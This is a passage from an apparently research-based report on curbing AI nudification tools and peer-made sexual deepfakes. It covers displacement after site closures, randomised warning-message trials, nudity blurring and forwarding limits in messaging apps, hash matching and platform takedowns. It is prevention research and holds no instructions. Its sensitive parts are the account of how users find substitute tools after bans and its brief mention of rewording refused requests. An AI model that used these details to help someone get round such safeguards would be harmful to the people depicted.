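The study makes a diffusion of benefits look very unlikely, because a general fall in sexual deepfakes would have shown up on at least one of these sites. It is weaker evidence that people moved, because nobody matched accounts between the closed site and the others. The study also has no weekly count for MrDeepFakes before it closed, so the quotient's denominator can't be calculated.

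The increase also looks too large to come from migration alone. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts between its opening and late 2023, or about 160 a week, and Website A's gain alone was more than four times that. MrDeepFakes was probably busier by 2025, and some people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 160 and 737.

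Improvements in image generators are a more likely explanation for part of the gain. Ordinary pornography sections would not benefit much from those improvements, so a synthetic control built from these sections would fall behind the deepfake section even if nothing had closed. The early rise on Website A fits this explanation, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British compliance deadline on 16 March.

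Counting posts on a request board doesn't measure how many images were made, either. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan request board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. *It Takes a Forum* found that only 62 of 17,702 image requests on a different 4chan board received an image. On the request board, however, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026.

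### When the files and the sellers move

The same month MrDeepFakes closed, a large site for sharing AI models removed models that imitate real people. About 5,000 of them reportedly reappeared on another host (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). Mentions on 4chan of models and other resources then rose briefly in July and August, which *It Takes a Forum* treats as possible displacement. Of the explicit models that Cui and colleagues traced through one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them. Files are easy to copy, so it is not surprising that a ban moved these files more than it destroyed them.

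Closing a tool, or calling for it to be banned, can also draw attention to it. The maker of an early undressing app withdrew it in June 2019, the day after an article about it appeared. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that mentions of the app on 4chan's request board peaked at 4,705 in the week after the article. When a British MP called for a ban on another app in 2021, Google searches for it and its competitors rose. That app is now defunct, but an identical one has replaced it, and sellers of new tools put the names of defunct ones in their advertisements to attract people looking for them.

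This makes switching easier than the third prediction assumes. A burglar who finds new locks on a street has to work out where to go next, but a user who asks on Reddit why a nudification bot has vanished may get a link to another in the same thread, as in an exchange described in *It Takes a Forum*. The person who replies often has a reason to help, because many tools give free credits to users who recruit others. One large site claims to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million in commission, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

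Taking away rewards and credits can help. In October 2025 one app changed its terms so that it could end its rewards and cancel users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply on the Reddit forums that *It Takes a Forum* followed, and most of the remaining ones were complaints. However, some users moved to alternatives.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, a number that later grew. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that his office had served eight defendants, two had settled, and 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California".

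Nobody seems to have published traffic for those 11 sites before and after they closed, or for their competitors in California. The closest figures are for the market as a whole. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten of the leading sites received a combined total of more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the ten had 1.98 million visits, over twice its monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025.

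If the figures are taken at face value, the other nine sites lost visits overall, since that one site gained about a million while all ten together gained only about 400,000. This would fit visitors moving between tools while the total hardly changed. But the two comparisons use slightly different starting periods, and no evidence connects the movement to the lawsuit.

The number of closed sites may also overstate the number of closed businesses, because many sites share an operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue suggests that operators keep spare addresses partly to guard against takedowns. A user who loses one address may be back with the same company through another a minute later. That would count as complete displacement in the quotient, even though the user never had to look for a substitute.

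The market for these tools has survived. Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month of 2023 across 34 providers, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 40.1 million a month across 181 sites between December 2025 and March 2026. The second count covers far more sites, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.

### Services that leave one country

Australia offers the best chance to test properly whether users move. The provider that withdrew from Australia in 2025 after eSafety's warning ran three of the most used nudification services, which had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month (eSafety, 2025). In May 2026, eSafety (2026) announced action against another service, whose Australian traffic had risen sharply over six months to nearly 40,000 visits in March.

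The timing suggests that some users switched. If the second service had started with no visitors and all its new ones had come from the three that left, it would have taken up 40% of the lost traffic, a quotient of −0.4. The true share could be lower, because the service already had some visitors and the Grok scandal in January sent people looking for such tools. It could be higher, since other services may have gained too. The 40% figure is only an illustration without the total traffic for all services or a comparison country.

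eSafety announced in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* that three more services had withdrawn. A month earlier, it had ordered one service, with 50,000 visits a month, to check its users' ages. If any of the three left without an order of its own, that would be a diffusion of benefits among suppliers, because action against one company would have persuaded another to leave. As with the earlier withdrawal, no published figures show what their Australian users did next.

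No such figures exist for Indonesia and Malaysia either, which blocked Grok in January 2026.

### Why this says little about adolescents

The forum studies cover people who had already spent a lot of money or time on deepfakes. On MrDeepFakes, buyers who named a price paid an average of $87.50 for a video. On the 4chan request board, a small core of producers kept the board active, and the busiest made 780 items in 41 days. These people know where else to go and have skills they don't want to waste, so they are the most likely to move when a site closes.

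Their targets differ as well. Website A allows fakes only of adults who meet its criteria for fame, and MrDeepFakes had a similar rule, which it enforced badly. A fake of a classmate would break the rules of both sites, so their post counts can't show whether boys stopped making such images. The 4chan request board is more relevant, since posters there often described the women they wanted undressed as girlfriends, colleagues or classmates. Cui and colleagues reported that 55.8% of images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities. But the posters are anonymous, and nobody knows how many are under 18.

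Communities also move more easily when someone leads them, and a boy who has lost an app has no leader to tell him where other users went. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined two other forums that left Reddit after it banned or restricted them, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who blame their looks for their loneliness. Leaders organised both moves, but both communities still posted less on their new sites than on Reddit.

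Adolescents may not give up easily when a tool closes, because most can now switch to another with little effort. A boy who uses a simple app has no reputation or collection to leave behind, and the next app may work in almost the same way. The rough quotient was low in the Reddit case, when the only tools were difficult and the community was the main source of help. The 2025 closure, when established alternatives were already open, was followed by large increases elsewhere. This is roughly what the third prediction implies about substitutes that are easy to switch to, though too many other things changed between 2018 and 2025 for two cases to prove it.

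### Data that would settle it

Apple and Google could answer much of the question from their own records. They know which accounts had a nudification app when they removed it from their stores and, for many of those accounts, whether the owner is under 18. They could count how many of these minors searched for or installed a similar app in the next three months, and compare them with adults. Nobody would need to see a name or an image. This would give *d* for app stores directly and also test the second prediction.

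A researcher could use the Australian withdrawals to calculate a displacement quotient for websites, by adding up monthly visits to every known tool from Australia and from New Zealand for the six months before and after November 2025. The three withdrawn services would be the treated area, all the other tools the neighbouring area, and New Zealand the control. The same method would work for California and a state where the 11 sites stayed open. Traffic companies already sell such estimates, though these are unreliable for small sites and don't separate children from adults.

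Only a survey can show whether fewer pupils made images, and it would have to be much larger than Thorn's. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% of pupils to 0.5% would require about 4,700 pupils in each round. The Czech survey was nearly six times that size, so this is feasible, but the first round would have to run before the next closure. The survey should also include a question about what pupils did when a tool stopped working, to identify those who asked a friend.

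## Warnings shown before a search or an upload

A warning leaves a tool available but gives the user a reason not to use it. Someone persuaded by a warning should be less inclined to look for another tool than someone whose usual app has closed, though nobody has tested this. The fourth prediction was that a prompt at the moment of decision works better than a general message given earlier. Two randomised experiments support part of this prediction: their warnings cut the number of young men who went ahead by about a third. No experiment has compared a warning with an earlier general message, and no published trial has set out to include anyone under 18.

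### Risk, excuses and a pause

A warning can work through some of Clarke's five mechanisms. Telling users that the act is a crime, or that the police may trace it, raises the risk they see. Stating the rule or the harm removes the excuse of not knowing. A warning that users have to close also makes them pause, which adds a little effort. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use routine activity theory in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* to argue that such messages make people feel watched, so a search engine can act as a guardian.

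Research on labels for machinery, medicines and poisons has shown which warnings people tend to obey. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, complain that crime prevention has largely ignored this research. A message has to be believable, and people are more likely to comply if it catches their attention, is short and clear, comes from a source they trust, and names both the hazard and how to avoid it. Colours, symbols and words such as "caution" help if they match the degree of danger.

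### An experiment on a fitness website

Prichard and colleagues wanted to observe people who didn't know they were being studied, so they used a honeypot, a realistic but fake opportunity to do something wrong. A commercial agency built them a men's fitness website, which carried advertisements for a fake pornography site. The advertisements offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

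Between August 2019 and March 2020 the fitness site received visits from 28,902 internet addresses, and 528 people clicked on the advertisement. Software randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups. The first went straight to the fake site's landing page. The second saw a full-screen warning, endorsed by the Australian regulator eSafety, that read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18". The third saw the same text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and the police arrest him. People could turn back at the warning or continue to the landing page. Anyone who clicked "enter" there saw a maintenance notice, so nobody uploaded anything.

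| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the landing page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 | 76 | 94 |
| Share who tried to enter | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Relative fall | | 28% | 37% |

The text warning cut the share who tried to enter by 17 percentage points, a relative fall of 28%, and the animated warning cut it by 22 points, a relative fall of 37%. Across both warning groups, the relative fall was a third, or one person turned away for every five warned. The samples were small, so the true relative fall could be anywhere from about 9% to 43% for the text and from 21% to 50% for the animation. The difference between the two warnings could easily be chance. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the text alone had caught people's attention, so the animation added little.

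Of the 177 people who saw the text warning, 79 (45%) went no further, far more than the net fall of 28%. Some of those 79 would have left at the landing page anyway, as more than a third of unwarned people did. Those who continued past the warning were more determined, and 78% of them clicked "enter", compared with 64% of unwarned people who reached the same page. A company that counts only the people who turn back at its warning will therefore overstate how many it has stopped.

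The group sizes are a problem. With equal odds of assignment, each group would have had about 176 people, and chance would almost never produce one as small as 102. Prichard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their algorithm, which doesn't guarantee equal groups, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. If the software gave the three groups different odds, the comparison is still fair. If more people dropped out of the unwarned group later, for example when the team deleted repeat visits and suspected bots, those who remained may not be typical, and the 60% would be less reliable.

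The experiment also measured attempts to enter a site, and some of these men were probably just curious about free pornography. The warning may have made them worry that the site itself held illegal material. Prichard and colleagues accept this, but argue that keeping people off a site where they might share a picture is still a form of prevention. The experiment can't show whether the message or just the interruption turned men away, because no group saw a pop-up without a warning. No one knows what the men did after they turned back.

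### The earlier experiment

The same team had started an earlier experiment on the fitness site in November 2017, using a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter. Of those who saw a message about police monitoring (81 people) or criminal law (99 people), about 50% did, a relative fall of 32%.

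The two experiments used different temptations and produced much the same result, which makes it more believable. But they aren't fully independent, because a third of the visitors in the later experiment came through ordinary searches, and the agency thought most of them had first found the site during the earlier one.

CrimeSolutions, the United States Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, rates online warnings against sexual material involving children "Effective", meaning they are likely to achieve their aims. The rating seems fair for young men on the open web, but it covers people looking for such material, which is a different act from making a fake nude of a classmate.

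### Google, Pornhub and a dark web search engine

Google has shown a warning above its results since 2013 when someone appears to be searching for child sexual abuse material. In most countries, the old warning directed people mainly to hotlines for reporting it. In February 2025, Google replaced that warning in several countries with one that stressed the consequences of such searches and linked to confidential help. Umbach and colleagues, a team of Google staff and outside experts, measured how often people searched for such material again in the same session.

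A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new message with anything else that changed at the time. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the new message:

effect = (new-message countries after − before) − (comparison countries after − before)

As an invented example, suppose the share of sessions with a repeat search fell from 30% to 27% in the countries with the new message and rose from 25% to 26% in countries where nothing changed. Without the new message, the first share would presumably have risen by one point too, so the estimated effect is −3 − 1 = −4 points. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of earlier data to check this.

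Umbach and colleagues compared 696,653 sessions in nine countries with 371,673 in five countries where Google had never shown the warning. The new message cut repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.0. When they kept only the European countries, the fall was 5.6 points. They abandoned a third analysis, which compared languages within the same countries, because the trends weren't parallel beforehand. In March 2025 the police in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, arrested a former politician over such material, and many people there apparently searched once to read about it. Umbach and colleagues think this made the effect look smaller in those weeks.

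Google's 3.8-point gain isn't comparable to the 17 and 22 points from the fitness site. The fitness-site figures compare a warning with no warning, whereas Google's compares a better warning with an older one. The Google study doesn't measure the effect of having any warning at all, which could be much larger.

The study also covers only one session at a time. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who stops searching looks the same in Google's records as someone who continues elsewhere, so the study can't detect displacement.

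Pornhub's British site showed a warning together with a chatbot called reThink, which pointed people to a helpline. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report*, the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. In 82% of sessions, the user made no further searches that triggered the warning after seeing it once. Searches that triggered it also declined over the period. But everyone who made such a search got the warning, so we can't tell how many would have stopped without it. The warning also replaced the search results, and people who get no results often give up. The decline is suggestive, but it wasn't compared with the trend on a similar site without a warning.

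The third platform, Ahmia, is a search engine for the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. It blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested eight wordings and a neutral message on Ahmia over 70 days in 2025. On seven of those days, software chose the message at random for each of 162,873 warnings. People shown the neutral message clicked for help 12.2% of the time. All eight wordings did better. The best, which stressed the harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76%, to a rate of roughly 20%.

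Neither the wording nor the redesign as a whole clearly changed how many such searches people made. This result is less discouraging than it sounds, partly because the estimate is imprecise: the odds that a search was of this kind could have fallen by a quarter or risen by 13%. The warning also appears after a search, so it can prevent only later ones, and Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so it can't tell whether someone came back. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already achieved much of the possible reduction, as these searches fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while total use of the site doubled.

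All three platforms also withheld the material, so the warning was never the only measure. Only the fitness site let people go ahead after reading the warning. The honeypot experiments are therefore better evidence of what a warning can do by itself, even though they are thousands of times smaller.

### Wording and placement

The "barely legal" experiment also tested messages about harm, including harm to the viewer. These messages had smaller effects than the legal messages, and the effects could have been due to chance, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues. Later honeypot work by the same team found that messages offering confidential help turned away about as many people as threatening ones. For adults, the risk mechanism has the firmest support, but offers of help also work.

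Surveys that ask people to rate warnings have produced similar findings on deterrence. Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024) summarises research in which people thought messages about illegality and harm were most likely to stop further searching, and messages about relieving distress or gaining control were most likely to make someone seek help. On Ahmia, however, harm messages drew the most clicks to the self-help programme and distress messages the fewest of the eight. People's opinions of a warning seem to be a poor guide to how they respond to it.

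Placement can matter more than wording. *Trigger for change* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026) reports that Google accidentally removed the link to a helpline when it simplified its British warning during the Covid-19 pandemic. Visits from the warning fell from about 200 a week to none, and returned once Google restored the link. Smith and colleagues work for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the child protection charity that runs the helpline. They also report that Bing's British warning drew 47% more clicks per display after Microsoft moved it to the top of the page, named the helpline clearly and added the word "confidential". Umbach and colleagues found that the share of British sessions with a click for help rose from 0.5% to 1.7% after the 2025 redesign. Across the nine countries in their main analysis, the share was 0.73%, or about 5,000 of the sampled sessions.

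Counting clicks for help is a sensible way to judge warnings for adults who worry about a sexual interest in children, but it is much less useful for warnings aimed at a boy who wants a fake nude of a girl in his class. Safe Online notes that warnings often address people with a paedophilic interest, although many people who view such material have other motives, including boredom and loneliness. A fourteen-year-old who reads a question about urges to view images of children will probably think the message is meant for someone else. The fitness site's wording has a similar gap, because he may not intend to share the picture and may tell himself that a fake doesn't count. A warning for him that followed the design research would name the act he is about to commit and state the law where he lives.

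### Do people stop noticing?

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Smith and colleagues found signs of it on Pornhub, where requests for information about the helpline fell faster than the searches that triggered the warning. They also found signs of it at Mega, a cloud storage company that shows a warning to anyone who follows a link it has disabled. The share of people who clicked for help there was mostly between 1% and 2%, and it gradually fell after the launch in May 2024.

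Both declines may also have occurred because the people most willing to seek help clicked early, leaving a more reluctant group to see the later warnings. There are no records of individuals that would distinguish this from habituation. Changing the message seems to help in either case. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report on the Ahmia experiment by Protect Children, the Finnish organisation behind the self-help programme, recommends that platforms rotate their messages regularly.

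These declines are in requests for help, but a warning can keep deterring people who never click on anything. The Google study has better evidence on whether deterrence lasts. The reduction in repeat searches became clear about two weeks after the launch and seemed to stabilise from the seventh week to the fourteenth, when the data end. On Ahmia, where the message changed daily, clicks did not detectably decline over ten weeks.

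A pupil who makes a single picture may see the warning only once, so habituation to it should matter little. But he will have clicked through many other pop-ups on his phone and may dismiss this one as quickly. The fitness site's warning filled the screen and required a choice, which makes it harder to ignore than a line of small print. The few adolescents who make many images are the most likely to get used to a warning, and they may account for a large share of the harm.

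### Image generators and searches for the tools

No one appears to have published a trial of a warning inside an image generator or on searches for nudification tools. The closest work is Rao and Thakur's *Think Twice Before You Search* (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. Rao and Thakur consider warnings on searches for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, and describe such searches as an under-studied route into sharing and creating images. The report grew out of a working group that includes major technology companies, survivors' organisations and privacy experts (Center for Democracy & Technology, *CDT Releases New Reports Geared Towards Online Safety*, 2025).

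A pupil who wants to make a deepfake would search for a tool, so a warning on searches for existing deepfakes could miss him. The American attorneys general who wrote to the search engines in 2025 asked for warnings on searches for the tools too. These warnings would also reach many people who don't intend to make one, including journalists, worried parents and girls who have just learned that a classmate used one of these tools on them. Google's redesigned message partly allows for this by also listing support for victims and ways to report, and a warning on searches for the tools would need to do the same.

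Smith and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the sectors where their charity's warnings are in use or in development, and plan to compare versions there before the project ends in June 2027. The warnings are about child sexual abuse material in general. Unless the team writes one about classmates, the results will be of little use for understanding peer-made images.

A company that runs an image generator also has to choose when to show the warning. If it appears whenever someone uploads a photograph of a person, nearly everyone who sees it will be doing something harmless, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture, and they will learn to click past it. If it appears only when someone asks for a nude, the service should be refusing the request anyway, so the warning can affect only what that person does next, whether that is rewording the request, looking for a tool with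 fewer restrictions or dropping the idea. Researchers should measure those later choices, although the company can see only the rewording.

Tools built to make sexual deepfakes have little reason to warn their users, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that hardly any of them verify ages. Warnings would therefore have to come from search engines, app stores and general image services, and their effect would depend on how many makers use those services. In the earlier invented comparison, a prompt did slightly worse than a talk because it reached only one maker in five. If the prompt turned back a third of those who saw it, as the warnings did with young men, it would prevent about 7% of images, compared with 5% for the talk. The 7% would be lower if some pupils turned back and then found another route.

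### Whether teenagers would respond in the same way

Prichard and colleagues excluded under-18s from recruitment for legal and ethical reasons. They aimed their social media advertisements at Australian men aged 18 to 22, and infer that most participants were between 18 and 32. They did not collect participants' ages, and they accept that some people lie about their age when they open an account. A few participants may therefore have been under 18, but there is no way to identify them.

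The same is true of Ahmia on a larger scale. In a survey of people who use it to look for child sexual abuse material, 45% said they were 18 to 24 and a substantial number said they were under 18, so some of the warnings in the randomised test must have reached minors. But these minors had gone to some trouble to reach the dark web, and probably have little in common with a pupil who finds an app through social media.

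Prichard and colleagues argue that their result should extend to people aged 15 to 17. Surveys show similar patterns of image-based abuse in that age group and among adults, and the warning was worded simply enough for teenagers to follow. They are more cautious about younger children because little is known about how to write messages for them.

The main evidence on the other side is a 2011 doctoral thesis by Zaikina-Montgomery on warnings meant to keep people away from legal pornography. Adolescents rated the warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did. Zaikina-Montgomery suggested that teenagers didn't believe it because they knew more about technology. Prichard and colleagues reasonably reply that their own message made no such threat and merely stated the law, which leaves less to disbelieve. The thesis also measured opinions, which predicted behaviour badly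 on Ahmia. Even so, the thesis is a reason to avoid claims about tracing or arrest that teenagers can see are exaggerated.

Teenagers might respond to warnings better than adults do. Many of them seem to be the ambivalent beginners whom Cornish and Clarke thought easiest to sway, and a warning could correct those who wrongly believe the images are legal. But the fitness-site visitors were probably alone, and a boy with friends round him may treat the warning as part of the dare. Without a trial, we can only guess how these effects balance.

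A large image service that already refuses these requests could test warnings without a honeypot. It could show half of its under-18 account holders a plain refusal and the other half a refusal with a warning, then count how many try again. Nobody would lose a protection they have now, and researchers would need only totals. If 40% tried again after a plain refusal, and the warning lowered that by as much as Google's new message did, the trial would need about 2,600 teenagers in each group. Running it for several months would show whether the effect outlasts a single session.

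That design would show whether a warning works on teenagers, but testing the fourth prediction also requires comparing the warning with an earlier talk. Researchers could randomly assign schools to hold a talk or not, then anonymously ask all their pupils whether they had made an image since. The service could show its warning in some towns and not in others, chosen separately from the schools. Because few pupils make these images, the survey would need many thousands of pupils, and the warning would have to reach a fair share of those who make the images for its effect to show.

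## Slowing the sharing of images and removing them

A warning before the upload comes too late for a boy who has already made the picture, but most makers then show it to somebody, and a service can still intervene at that point. Messaging apps can slow the sharing of the image before his friends see it, and platforms can remove it afterwards. The sixth prediction is that cutting the audience reduces making as well as spreading, because a boy who expects no reaction has less reason to start. Companies and researchers have measured some effects of slowing and removal on spreading, but apparently none on making.

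### What the audience gives the maker

A friend who sees the picture may laugh, ask for another or pass it on, and any of these rewards the maker. In 2016 Lauren Sherman and colleagues scanned teenagers' brains while showing them photographs, supposedly from Instagram, with either many likes or few. The teenagers were more likely to like a picture that looked popular, even if it showed drinking or smoking, and popular pictures produced more activity in brain regions involved in reward. The experiment concerned liking pictures, not making them, but it suggests how one friend's approval could lead others to approve too.

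A blur, a delay or a prompt takes effect before the maker's friends have reacted to the picture, so it can deny him the reward of their reaction. Removal usually comes after some of them have seen the picture. It limits the harm to the girl, but it can discourage the maker only if he expects it before he makes the picture.

### Nudity detection in messaging apps

Apple's version, Communication Safety, uses a model on the child's phone to estimate whether an incoming picture shows nudity. If so, the phone blurs the picture and lets the child leave it blurred, get help or view it anyway. The phone shows a similar warning before the child sends such a picture. According to Mediaweek's *Apple tightens the screws on under-18 iPhone use* (2026), Apple doesn't receive the image unless the user reports it.

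| Service | What it does | Setting for under-18s | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Messages | Blurs nude images; warns before viewing or sending | On by default | None known |
| Google Messages | Blurs nude images; warns before viewing, sending or forwarding | On by default | None known |
| Instagram direct messages | Blurs nude images; warns before sending or forwarding | On by default; under-16s need a parent's permission to turn it off | Company figures: 45% decided against forwarding; over 40% of blurred images stayed blurred |
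| WhatsApp | Limits how many chats a message can go to at once | Same limits as for adults | Company figure: 70% fewer "highly forwarded" messages |

On Apple devices, a child can't switch the feature off without a parent's permission, MacRumors reports. Google lets teenagers turn its version off unless a parent supervises the account. Coverage is less complete than the table suggests, because much of the sharing happens in other companies' apps. Apple says its feature covers its own services, such as Messages, AirDrop and shared photo albums, but only "some third-party apps".

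All these detectors look for nudity regardless of who is in the picture, so a convincing fake of a classmate should trigger the same warning as a real photograph, without anyone having to prove that it is fake. But the companies designed the warnings mainly for children who receive unwanted nudes or feel pressured to send one of themselves. A boy about to send a fake of somebody else may think a message about protecting his own privacy doesn't apply to him. The text that Apple showed when it announced the feature in 2021 is much more relevant to him, because it also said that the person in a picture might not want it seen.

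The phone also does not notify a parent, teacher or company when a child presses "send". In Clarke's terms, the feature therefore adds no risk of being caught, though it does add a little effort and alert conscience. The lack of notification is a deliberate choice to protect privacy, and it probably makes the feature less effective against a determined boy than against a hesitant one.

Meta published the Instagram figures in July 2025. They have no comparison group and cover adults as well as teenagers. Some people who start to forward a picture would change their minds without a prompt, so the 45% probably overstates the prompt's effect, as the share who turned back did in the fitness-site experiment. The 40% of images that stayed blurred will include many that strangers sent uninvited, which people have good reason not to open. A boy who knows that a blurred picture shows a girl in his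 class is presumably more curious to see it.

### Prompts against hostile replies and rumours

Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a reply that its software judged offensive. The company reported in 2021 that 34% of those prompted changed the reply or didn't send it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on the same platform, in which users who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who didn't. The two figures measure different things, since many of the changed replies were still offensive, the software misses some offensive tweets, and some users would have deleted the reply unprompted. Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later on, which gives some support to the idea that friction at the moment of sending can affect what people make next.

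TikTok tested a label on videos whose claims its fact-checkers couldn't confirm, and showed a prompt to anyone who tried to share one. The company reported that sharing fell by 24%.

These results apply only partly to fake nudes. A person can reword an angry reply, but a picture can only be sent or not sent. A label can inform someone who believes the rumour he is sharing, but the boy who made the fake already knows it is fake. The results apply better to classmates who receive the picture and are about to forward it, because they put no effort into making it and may not have thought about it at all. Since more teenagers seem to share these images than make them, a prompt on forwarding may matter more than one on first sending.

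### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp can't read the content of messages, but it limits how widely they can be forwarded. Since 2019, users worldwide have been able to forward a message to at most five chats at once. In April 2020, the company reduced this to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. Within weeks, it reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages.

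De Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, fed data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia into a model of how epidemics spread. They found that limits on forwarding could slow a message considerably but could not stop one that people were very keen to pass on.

The forwarding limits suit rumours that spread across a country, but they hardly affect sharing within a school. Suppose a boy posts a picture to a class group of 30, and three members each forward it to one other group of 30. About 120 pupils then have it, but each member is well below the five-chat limit, and the picture has been forwarded too few times for the stricter rule to apply. Neither limit would have applied in Almendralejo, where boys shared the fakes in two WhatsApp groups. To work in a school, a limit would have to act the first time someone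 forwards a nude image, as Instagram's prompt tries to do.

### Blocking images on the device

Some politicians want phones to block nude images instead of only warning about them. In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the British government said it wanted to work with technology companies to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. For debate in early 2026, Lord Nash, a former schools minister, and other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment requiring phones and tablets to carry tamper-proof software to prevent the recording, sending and viewing of child sexual abuse material. The manufacturer HMD already sells a children's phone in Britain with built-in software that blocks nude images.

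For peer-made deepfakes, the block on viewing matters most. A block on the camera does nothing, because the maker starts from a clothed photograph. But if his phone won't display nude images, the fake is useless to him even if he never meant to share it. This is the only measure in this group that could directly stop the 27% of makers in Thorn's survey who kept the image to themselves. It would work only if the phone identified him as a child, and he might have a laptop or an older phone.

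Apple has taken a small step in this direction by giving parents more control. Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit* describes an upcoming option that requires children to ask permission before visiting a website for the first time. A parent who uses it acts as a guardian when the child looks for a deepfake tool. But boys whose parents review every new website were probably not the most likely to make deepfakes even without it.

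The main technical difficulty is false alarms, because nearly all the pictures that teenagers send are harmless. Suppose 1,000 pupils each send 20 pictures a day, and ten of those 20,000 pictures are nude. A detector that catches 90% of nude images and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would raise about 109 alarms a day, of which only nine would be right. If each alarm only shows the sender a prompt, the mistakes add about a hundred taps a day, but the system would be unusable if every alarm went to a head teacher or the police. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs of a small boy that his father had taken for a doctor to look at. The police cleared the father, but Google didn't restore his account.

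In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the phones at each end can read the messages, so the company can't check pictures on its servers. Software on the phone can check a picture before it is sent or after it arrives, without weakening the encryption. Privacy campaigners worry that a government could then order the phone to report what the software finds. Apple met this objection in 2021, when it proposed to compare photographs bound for its cloud storage with a database of known abuse images and report accounts with many matches. It dropped the plan in 2022. The system would have missed a new fake of a classmate, because the picture would not have been in the database.

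### Fingerprints of images

Databases like that one rely on hash matching. As FOSI's *The Girls are Online* explains, software turns each picture into a "fingerprint", called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images already known to be abusive. The platform can then block a known picture without anyone looking at it again. (FOSI is the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit.)

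Two free services let people put images of themselves on such a list. Take It Down is for images of people under 18, and StopNCII is for adults. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs Take It Down in the United States, and the service predates the law of the same name. Both services compute the hash on the user's device and pass on only the hash, so users don't have to send the picture to a stranger. In Britain, Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation run Report Remove, where young people submit the image itself and trained analysts assess it.

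Hash matching is good at stopping a known picture from reappearing on a platform that takes part. It has three weaknesses against a fake that is going round a school:

- Someone must have the file. A girl who has only heard about the picture can't make a hash of it, and asking classmates to send it to her creates another copy.
- Each new fake needs its own hash. A boy who makes ten versions has made ten unknown pictures, and the matching can also miss a copy that somebody has altered.
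- Companies can check hashes on public posts and unencrypted messages but not, on their servers, in end-to-end encrypted chats.

The matching is therefore most useful once a fake spreads from private chats to public platforms. In guidance on the new law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, urges platforms to hash what they remove and share the hashes with these two services, so that one successful report protects the victim on several platforms.

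### Fifty fake nudes on X

Removal also depends on whether a platform acts when someone complains. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X. They generated nude images of five women who don't exist, checked with facial recognition software that the faces matched no real person, and posted each image ten times from new accounts. They then reported half of the 50 posts under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. American law makes platforms act on copyright complaints, but in 2024 only company policy required X to act on nudity reports.

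| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The 50 posts are not 50 independent tests, because X handled the reports in batches and removed all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other. It is safer to count five decisions in each group. X removed the pictures in all five copyright decisions and in none of the five under its nudity rule. If X had treated the two kinds of report alike, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 250 tries.

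The comparison was not entirely even, because the copyright reports had to contain more detail and a legal declaration. The posts also averaged only eight views each, and X might act faster on a picture that is spreading. These limitations are unlikely to explain why one kind of report got every image removed and the other got none removed.

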